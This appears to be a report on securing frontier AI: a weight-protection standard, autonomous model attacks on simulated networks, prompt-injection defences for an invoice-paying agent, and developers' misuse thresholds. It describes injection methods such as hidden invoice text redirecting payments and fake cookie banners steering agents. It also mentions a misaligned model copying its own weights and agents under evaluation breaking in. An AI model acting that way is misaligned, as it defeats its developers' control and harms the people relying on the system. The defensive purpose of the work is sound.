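"Withstand OC5" is a performance-based goal, so an architect can't build from it directly. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a more specific standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It sets out 43 controls in ten families, written as an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It is intended mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth stealing even if it never sold access to them.

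The standard bases its requirements on the attacker that the design must withstand. It requires the developer to keep its most important models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", which run only code that the developer has tested and signed.

| | Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | Control of emanations, PE-19(1) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can do | Bribe, blackmail or plant an employee | Reconstruct data from radio signals or power use |
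| Requirement | Two authorised people approve any operation on the weights, one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group | Radio shielding around the rooms and a separately conditioned power supply |
| Possible test | One person tries to copy the weights alone, and the system refuses | Engineers look for signals outside the walls while the machines run |
| Residual risk | Two people who collude | Leaks through a gap that the engineers did not measure |

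Thiergart and colleagues recommend dual authorisation because a private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, so it has to assume that one of them may be working for someone else. Criminals can bribe staff too, which makes dual authorisation worth having well below SL5. The case for shielding depends much more on whether the design must withstand states. Shielding blocks side-channel attacks, which were among the methods RAND's experts disagreed about most.

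The two controls also differ in how long they take to introduce. A company could probably set up dual authorisation in a few months. Shielding goes in the walls, floor and ceiling, so adding it to a finished data centre would mean rebuilding much of the centre. More secure AI chips would take longer still. Their makers need years to develop new security features, so a developer that wants better chips in 2029 has to talk to them now. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that the threat models of commercial chips exclude physical attacks.

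For this reason, the first draft covers only measures with long lead times. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of deciding to. (The SL5 Task Force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months.) Later versions will add most of the controls that high-security government systems already use.

Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights out of the building, which they call a form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to help, but they include no controls specifically for this attacker. That gap looks more urgent after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents under evaluation than it probably did in March.

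Some of the standard's controls work however the attacker got in. For example, one control limits how much data can physically leave an enclave in a given time. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries at most 100 kilobytes a second. Copying everything would then take about 230 days, even for an intruder with complete control of the machines inside. Such a control is especially valuable when nobody knows how capable attackers will be in three years.

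### What AI does for weaker attackers

That uncertainty is the main difficulty with applying the nuclear method to AI. A data centre takes years to build, and in that time AI may change what a small group can do.

The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures whether a model can break into them without human help. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much harder range.

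Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, which include separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI had not planted a way in. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

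| Model (all from OpenAI) | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours given in several news reports was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be very high for an attack at this price. AISI had spent five months building the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. If the institute that measures these capabilities was wrong about a period of months, a designer should not rely on anyone's forecast for 2029.

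RAND's OC1 attacker, an amateur, has several days and up to $1,000, enough for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. In 2024, few people would have expected an amateur to take over a hardened network on that budget.

However, an amateur could not simply repeat the test, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security staff, so the result does not show whether a model could work for 15 hours without anyone noticing. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, which AISI described as "a position of assumed compromise" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The test is therefore weak evidence about breaking in from outside, but much better evidence about what happens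 afterwards.

The National Cyber Security Centre advised AISI on the range. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, likewise says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). AISI regards the results as a minimum. It says there is no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

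Of these caveats, the one about safeguards is most likely to stop applying, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models with abilities comparable to the Astra models' may appear in 2027.

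RAND defined its classes by people, time and money, so they can stay as they are, but the feasibility scores need to change. RAND said in 2024 that its scores described current feasibility and that some might shift substantially. The first methods to rescore are those that resemble what the models did in Zero Energy, such as finding new vulnerabilities and extending access within a network. The test provides no evidence that AI has made it easier to bribe an employee or pick up radio signals through a wall.

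The new evidence mostly supports improving software and monitoring first, which a company can do within months. It adds little to the case for shielded buildings, which still rests on what states could already do.

The purchasing team also has to revise its design basis. It still assumes the fraudster has €5,000, but that sum may soon pay for about thirty attacks on the company's network by a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. The fraudster, who could previously only send emails, may then get into the server that holds the supplier register. The team therefore moves the register to a separate system and requires two people to approve any change to it.

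### Whether to build for the top level now

The main argument for starting now is that the buildings and chips take several years, so a developer that waits for proof that a state is trying to steal its weights could have them too late. The SL5 Task Force expects that, on the present course, developers will automate AI research before they reach SL5, so the most valuable models would exist before the protection did. The IAEA reasons similarly about new nuclear facilities. It suggests that states consider designing for a stronger attacker than the current assessment indicates, because upgrades to a working plant are expensive.

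The costs are also large, and construction is only part of them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later study of how to protect research ideas, concludes that the top two security levels would probably change how an organisation works. Researchers might have to work in isolated groups, with limits on whom they talk to and where they travel. Protecting ideas conflicts with productivity more than protecting weights does, because people carry ideas in their heads. Even a modest loss of productivity is expensive. To use invented figures, if the rules take up 10% of the time of 1,000 researchers who each cost the company $1 million a year, the company loses $100 million a year. It may also fall behind competitors that accept weaker security.

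Some kinds of work might become impossible. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out training a model across several sites. The draft also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. A network with no outside connections cannot serve customers over the internet, which is how most developers earn money.

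A developer could do all this and still not be safe from OC5. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough, and whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against a state. They also say that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content in training data. In nuclear security, a state could decide that an operator need not design against an attacker with a billion dollars, and take responsibility for that threat itself. No government has clearly done this for AI developers, so a company that builds for SL5 alone is taking on part of a state's job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the measures may be unachievable without government help.

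The choice also depends on how much damage a theft would do. If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, a thief who steals today's weights gains only a few months' lead in cyber capability. That weakens the case for protecting an ordinary commercial model at the top level. The argument is much weaker for a model that can do AI research, because a few months of automated research might be very valuable and the developer may never release that model or anything like it.

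On balance, developers at the frontier should commit now to whatever they cannot add later, such as suitable sites, shielding in new buildings and agreements with chip makers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise organisations that think they may eventually need the top levels to identify and plan the measures that take a long time to put in place now, even if full protection is years away. Dual authorisation and limits on outgoing data are also worth introducing early, because they help against weaker attackers. The restrictions on travel, conversation and everyday coding can wait, provided the developer has decided what will trigger them.

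Critical intelligence parameters suit this purpose well. A developer might write that it will activate SL5 when an open-weight model solves a range as hard as Zero Energy with human defenders present, or when its own models can run research projects without supervision. The threshold has to leave enough time to act, because if activation takes six months, a trigger set at the dangerous capability itself leaves the developer unprotected for six months. In AISI's tests, models progressed from a weakly defended network to a hardened one in under eight months, so the developer should set its trigger at least one such step before it needs the protection.

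## Writing requirements for an agent that reads untrusted text

Both attackers in the purchasing team's design basis, the outside fraudster and the registered supplier, can put text into the model's input. The team has to decide what the system must still refuse to do after that text has fooled the model.

### What a usable requirement contains

A usable requirement specifies the asset, the condition under which the system must protect it, the limit on what may go wrong, and a test. The requirement "The assistant must resist prompt injection", which the team has already rejected as untestable, includes none of these.

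Breaking the goal into tasks doesn't solve this. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on requirements for AI agents, divides the goal "Resist Manipulation" into tasks such as matching known attack templates, flagging disguised encodings, logging the attempt and alerting an operator. Programmers can build all of that, though it will raise some false alarms. But the company could complete every task and still pay a fraudster whose email matched no template.

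"No text from an email can change the payee of a payment" is a much better requirement. The asset is the payment, the condition is any text in an email, and the limit is zero changes. To test this, the team can again replace the model with a script that always requests the wrong payee.

Precise wording also exposes gaps. The team assumed that its register check already met this requirement, but the check only confirms that an account belongs to *some* registered supplier. A dishonest supplier could hide text that makes the assistant pay a competitor's order into the dishonest supplier's own account, and the payment would pass the check because that account is in the register. The team rewrites the requirement: the payment service pays each order only to the supplier named on it, at the account in the register, whatever text the assistant has processed. The new wording suggests a different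 design, in which the assistant supplies an order number and never an account number.

A narrow requirement should also come with a list of what it doesn't cover. One set of OpenAI's safeguards for agents that open links is meant to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL itself. OpenAI says these safeguards don't make a page's content trustworthy or browsing safe in every sense. Other controls have to cover those risks.

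A limit of zero failures makes sense only where ordinary code enforces it. For anything that depends on the model's judgement, such as reading the amount on a scanned invoice, the team should set a maximum error rate and test against it.

### Why training is not enough

Because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, training makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar problem in computer vision, where images designed to fool a model still succeed after more than a decade of research. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers defeated a combination of two training methods every time, and 12 other defences about as easily. In December 2025,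 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

For invoices, even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. Honest suppliers also write "Please note our new bank account". If the notice is false and the model believes it, the model has made a factual error. Training on text will not teach it the correct account, which is recorded in the supplier register.

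Designers therefore assume that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants. The NCSC describes the possible impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. With the purchasing assistant as first built, such an attacker could draft payments and search every department's orders.

### The order of responses

A designer has five responses to such a threat, in order of preference: remove the dangerous function, restrict it, detect abuse, limit the damage, and accept the remaining risk. ISO/IEC ranks safe design above guards and warnings for the same reason.

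Removing a function is best because it leaves no control to maintain or test. The purchasing team removes the assistant's saved notes, which let hidden text from March affect payments in April. The notes made the assistant slightly more convenient, but no payment depended on them.

The company can't remove payments, so it restricts them. The assistant may name an order, and ordinary code decides who gets the money. This makes the system somewhat less flexible, because an invoice without an order number now has to go to a clerk.

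Detection ranks lower because detectors miss attacks and also stop honest mail. Suppose the company receives 15,000 invoices a year and 40 hostile emails, and a filter catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 36 correct alarms and 150 false ones, so about four alarms in five are false, and clerks will soon stop taking them seriously. (These figures are invented.)

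The team limits the damage with the daily cap of €100,000 on payments, in line with the finance director's limit on a single incident. There is a good case for prioritising the cap over detection, because it also limits losses from attacks that nobody recognises. Finally, a manager accepts the remaining risk in writing.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other organizations start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

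The simplest design is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text in them cannot influence it. This suits a clerk who asks whether an order is still open. It would be useless for reading invoices, because the model would have to see their text.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of steps before it reads any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing John Doe, and then opens the calendar. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, although it can change what the email says.

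That gap is serious for payments. If the plan is "read the invoice, then pay the account on it", an attacker can supply the account without changing the plan. *CapLite* (2026) closes the gap by tying the values in each action to the user's own request. The paper also tests a version in which the planner, after reading untrusted text, may add further actions that change data. In that version, 53 attacks succeeded, or 0.7% of attempts. Designers have a strong incentive to allow such additions because many real tasks change as the agent learns more. But *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that revises its plan along the way lets outside data influence the plan.

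The map-reduce pattern isolates documents from each other by starting a separate model for each file. Each model has no tools, and the system accepts only a narrow answer from it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of an agent that collects a month's invoices for the accounts department. Each isolated model returns only a yes or no on whether its file is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a real one.

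### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, goes further by controlling the data as well as the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a clerk types "Pay the invoice that Meyer sent this morning".

1. A privileged model reads the clerk's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the account and amount, and calls the payment tool.
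2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the account and amount. The interpreter stores them as variables, with labels recording where they came from and who may read them. The privileged model never sees their contents.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the labels and allows or denies the call. The account came from an email, so the policy denies it.

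CaMeL's protection against attacks depends heavily on its policies. In reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it blocked every attack with its policies on, but in one group of trials with the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. One of their rules reads:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the program", so the rule forbids the program from ever sending money when the recipient or amount is tainted, meaning derived from an untrusted source. Any value computed from several others takes the label of the least trusted one, so an attacker's account number stays tainted even if the model reformats it. If a program breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it and the privileged model tries again. The check treats loops conservatively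 and may reject some safe programs.

For the clerk's request, this rule would stop every payment, honest or not, because both values come from the invoice. The problem extends beyond CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL's designers placed payments directed by a document outside their threat model, and that four independent systems fail on the same few cases. A label can show that an account number came from an email, but not whether it is the supplier's real account. To pay invoices safely, the company needs to take each value from a trusted record instead of the email. The register can supply the account, and the order can supply the maximum the company owes.

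### What the restrictions cost

Estimates of how much usefulness CaMeL sacrifices vary widely. Many come from AgentDojo, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that covers banking, messaging, travel and office work. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that defences of this type reduce the number of completed tasks by up to 30%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *ROPE* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on a different benchmark, AgentDyn.

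The two worst results come from researchers with a competing design, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL to its test setup. A team that tuned CaMeL to one job would probably do better. Still, the loss is real, and *ROPE* shows how it can arise. Another defence in its comparison hid senders' addresses from the planner, which then made up an address when asked to write to someone in the inbox. An assistant that invented account numbers in this way would be dangerous even without an attacker.

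In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to write out every branch in advance, including what to do if a cookie banner appears. They say the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but that figure allows five attempts and relies on someone picking out the successful one. On 109 tasks, apparently those that the unprotected agent had solved, the protected agent solved 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft that calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

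Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that the fixed plan doesn't stop, which they call branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because closing cookie banners was part of the plan. The purchasing team would have the same problem if its plan was to pay any invoice that matched the order and a model decided whether they matched. A supplier would only need to get the model to answer "yes". Ordinary code should make any comparison that leads to a payment.

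Kolluri and colleagues argue that counting completed tasks undervalues these defences. Commercial agents such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve risky actions, so their scores include tasks completed with a lot of human help. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini model and no approvals allowed, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks. FIDES completed 50.1%, and the paper's own system, PRUDENTIA, which gives the planner information about the security rules, completed 59.1%. The restrictions can therefore save people some of the work of approving actions.

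PRUDENTIA also lets a person vouch for a piece of data once. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email, and the agent doesn't have to ask ten times. This would be a poor fit for invoices, because a clerk who vouches for an email with white-on-white text has approved words they couldn't see. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

*INFUSE* (2026) provides some evidence against the whole approach. It tested a control modelled on CaMeL in agents that run shell commands, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL. Of the defences added in that experiment, only a specially trained model helped measurably. A likely reason the CaMeL-style control made little difference is that one shell command can do almost anything, while a payment tool takes a payee and an amount, which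 a rule can check. It is therefore worth replacing broad tools with narrow ones before choosing an architecture.

Successors to CaMeL continue to appear, including one for several cooperating agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The purchasing team doesn't need any of them for invoices, because the steps are the same every time, so programmers can write the plan themselves. A planner is worth adding when users make requests that nobody could list in advance.

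### The joint guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most detailed official advice on such systems. The directorate wrote it with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance describes five categories of risk. The agencies arrange their recommendations by stage, from design to operation, so the last column matches them to the categories only roughly.

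| Risk category | The agencies' example | What it asks of a design |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool, inherits that access and approves payments | The least access that the task needs, and credentials that expire when the job ends |
| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions once, at start-up, and relies on the old answer after an attacker takes over a component | A fresh authorisation check for every request, and barriers between agents |
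| Behaviour | A patching agent deletes firewall logs because a user asked and its permissions allowed it | Explicit prohibitions, and human approval before high-impact actions |
| Structural | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then one picks a malicious tool | Limits on resource use, a list of approved tools and versions, and checks on what tools return |
| Accountability | Several agents share in approving a payment, and nobody can tell which one caused an error | Complete logs that the agents cannot alter, with the source of each result |

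The advice on approval is especially useful. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise, an agent that an attacker has fooled would judge whether its own next action was risky.

Other recommendations need rewriting before anyone can test them. The agencies say that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources", but this relies on the model to judge trust, which it does unreliably. A testable version would require ordinary code to label each source and block certain actions when the label is "untrusted". The National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) counts more than 100 recommended practices, so a small team also has to decide which matter most.

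The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out a purchasing assistant. The team could reply that reading an invoice is a low-risk task if other software decides whether to pay. That argument is reasonable for the new design, but it would not have justified the old one, in which the model chose the account.

Finally, the agencies suggest reducing or eliminating low-value processes before automating them. The purchasing company finds that 20 large suppliers send 9,000 of its 15,000 invoices. It asks them to send electronic invoices in a standard format that ordinary software can read, so no model has to process those invoices or any text hidden in them.

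### The assistant's requirements

For the remaining 6,000 invoices, the software starts a new model call for each email. The model receives only that email, has no tools, and returns an order number, an invoice number and an amount. Code rejects any reply in the wrong format. The payment service looks up everything else and sends the invoice to a clerk if something doesn't match. Clerks' questions go to a separate action selector. All the details in this example are invented.

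| Threat | Requirement | Design decision | Test | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text redirects a payment | The service pays each order only to the supplier named on it, at the account in the register | The register is the approved list of payees, and the model cannot supply an account | A script in place of the model adds a fraudster's account to every reply. No money goes there | Someone tricks the two people who approve changes to the register |
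| A supplier inflates an invoice, or a reminder leads to a second payment | No payment exceeds the unpaid value of the goods received | Code compares the amount with order, warehouse and payment records | Submit an invoice that is one cent too high, then a paid invoice again | A warehouse worker confirms goods that never arrived |
| Hidden text affects later payments | No text from one email enters the model's input for another | The assistant has no saved notes | Put an unusual phrase in one email and search all later inputs for it | A programmer adds a memory feature later |
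| Hidden text leaks a competitor's prices | The model that reads an email cannot reach other suppliers' data | The model has no database access, and code writes the reference line | An email asks for a planted price, which must not appear in any payment | The model provider still receives the invoices |
| An attacker steals the database login, or a clerk looks up other departments' orders | Each credential gives only the clerk's own access and expires after five minutes | The system issues a new credential for each question | Reuse a credential after six minutes, and request another department's order. Both fail | An attacker acts within the five minutes |
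| The assistant splits an invoice to avoid the second approval | A second clerk approves any payment that takes a supplier's seven-day total above €10,000 | The service adds up the payments | Submit two drafts of €7,000 | Two drafts eight days apart |
| The provider withdraws the model | Clerks can pay every invoice on its due date without the model | A manual form leads to the same checks | Work without the model for one day each quarter | The outage lasts for weeks |
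| An attack that nobody foresaw | The service pays out at most €100,000 a day | Only the finance director can raise the cap | Submit payments that total €100,001 | Smaller thefts continue for several days |

One requirement in the second row covers two threats because the unpaid value is zero after full payment. The team could have written a separate rule for each threat, but two rules would need two sets of tests and might later conflict.

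### Where requirements conflict

The register of approved payees slows down legitimate payments. When a plumber who is not in the register repairs a burst pipe on a Friday, two people have to approve the new entry before the plumber can be paid. If that takes a week, employees will find ways around it, such as paying the plumber through another supplier, which would make the register less trustworthy. The team therefore promises a decision within one working day and gives the building manager a payment card with a €500 limit.

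Strict matching creates work too. Suppliers add delivery charges or forget the order number, so on an average day a clerk has to check 12 of 60 invoices. At ten minutes each, that is two hours a day, or about €17,600 a year for 220 working days at €40 an hour. The team estimated the losses from inflated invoices and double payments at €168,000 a year, so the check would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a fifth of those losses.

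Some requirements also conflict. The daily cap protects the company from a large theft, but at the end of the month genuine invoices, which the company has promised to pay on time, can add up to more than €100,000. The finance director can raise the cap for a day, but a patient fraudster would wait for that day. Short-lived credentials have a similar drawback. If the server that issues them fails, clerks can't look up orders, so the team has to include that server in its quarterly exercise.

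The joint guidance contains similar tensions. It asks agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but an attacker can easily overload the clerks by sending hundreds of ambiguous invoices. The team therefore puts emails from registered suppliers' usual addresses at the front of the queue. The agencies also want detailed logs of prompts, tool calls and memory, but warn that a store of sensitive information attracts attackers. The team keeps full emails for 90 days and only the extracted fields after that, knowing that an investigator may later need a deleted email.

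Human approval is the hardest requirement to get right. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), tighter controls on an agent's actions reduced its usefulness by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person approving actions when needed. Kolluri and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue, in which real users who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. The seven-day rule adds to this problem by raising the number of second approvals from 4 a day to 11.

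The team makes up for this by dropping approvals that achieve little. Of the 48 invoices a day that match, 30 are for less than €1,000. The code has already checked the payee, amount and delivery, and a clerk would only compare the same records again, so the service now pays these invoices without a clerk's approval. The clerk now makes 30 decisions a day instead of 60. Since the clerk no longer sees these small payments, a mistake in the order itself could go unnoticed, so an accountant checks five of them every day.

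## Setting safeguards against misuse by users

A company that gives its purchasing clerks an AI assistant can limit what a dishonest clerk does with it, because the company knows its clerks and gives each of them a login with narrow permissions. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public knows very little about its users. Most of them want help with homework or code, but a few may want help with a weapon, which would harm people who have no connection with the model. Ordinary code can check a supplier against a register, but it has no similar list for screening these requests, since the same explanation of how a virus spreads can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

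Developers of the most capable models set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will need stronger safeguards.

### From a harmful outcome to a threshold

The procedure starts from an outcome, such as a deliberate epidemic. Analysts list in general terms what an attacker would have to do, and ask what stops most people at each step. Suppliers who screen their customers make materials hard to get, and a chatbot does little to change that. In the laboratory, many people fail because they can't work out why an experiment went wrong. A model might be able to diagnose the failure, so that ability is worth measuring.

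Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one capability threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists who could design a new weapon. There are two thresholds because novices lack ordinary laboratory skill, while well-funded teams have that skill but can't recruit the specialist.

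The reasoning for cyber attacks is similar. Few people can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems, which limits the number of serious attacks. A model therefore reaches the threshold if it can do this work without their help.

Developers also need a baseline for measuring "help". If they compared each new model with the one before it, every step might look small, and no model would ever cross the threshold. For the CB-2 ability, Anthropic suggests comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological weapons. A fixed baseline prevents this problem, but a model can then cross the threshold while adding little to what people can already get elsewhere.

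Nobody can test directly whether a model would help cause an epidemic, so developers rely on substitutes such as exam questions and supervised exercises. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing these tests in advance because its best tests changed too often. It began to require an argument that a model was far enough below the threshold instead.

The November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much judgement goes into deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Teams of scientists used the model in an exercise related to CB-2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken the teams 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what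 score would have changed it. His complaint is reasonable, and it could be addressed by a rule like Article 9 of the EU AI Act, under which providers set their thresholds before they test. Developers could still change their tests between rounds.

### What the developers' frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in some areas. Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. The table compares what each company has said about misuse.

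| Developer and version | What triggers a safeguard | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4, July 2026 | A model reaches CB-1 or CB-2 | Filters on questions and answers, vetted access, bug bounties, protection of the weights | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, 2, April 2025 | "High": the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. "Critical": it could open new ones | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group. A board committee can overrule them |
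| Google DeepMind, 3.1, April 2026 | An early-warning test suggests that the model is approaching a critical level | A response plan, then a safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | "High": significant help towards a catastrophic scenario. "Critical": the model would uniquely enable one | No release at High, and a halt to development at Critical, until Meta has reduced the risk | A leadership team |

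Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attacks, although the company restricts cyber requests in its products. Google DeepMind says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which allows for errors in the tests. Meta's framework reflects its history of publishing model weights. A developer loses control of a model once its weights are public, so the main safeguard is deciding not to publish them.

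In every case the developer judges its own model, and well-informed outsiders may disagree. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

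Anthropic announced five days later that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's filing with the US financial regulator, in which it based the decision on future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done. The threshold concerns research, but it also matters for misuse because Anthropic recommends that developers at this level show that even users backed by a leading state could not use their models to cause a catastrophe.

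### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) listed safeguards for each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

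Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If the careful ones paused, the careless ones would determine the pace of development. It still promises to delay if it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and an independent trust must also approve the decision.

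Critics see this as a retreat. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, who had publicly criticised Anthropic, listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among his objections. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with examples of sacrifices it had made for safety, including its aggressive filtering of biology requests.

Both have a point. A pause by one company might achieve little, but outsiders could easily check the old rule, while the new conditions depend on Anthropic's own view of its competitors. The change matters less for known biological weapons, because Anthropic still plans to maintain filters at least as robust as its first "constitutional classifiers", and testers can measure their robustness. For new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request. For the industry, it recommends going further,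 to security roughly at RAND's fourth level.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026 and still appears to be current. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also appears to be current, though OpenAI (2026) added a separate document in May that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test so far in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. The company then paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical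 cyber level, according to its *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began a limited release. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

The wording "cannot rule out" lowers the evidence needed to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI acted before it had proved that Astra was dangerous, which makes sense when the tests are imperfect and the harm could be severe.

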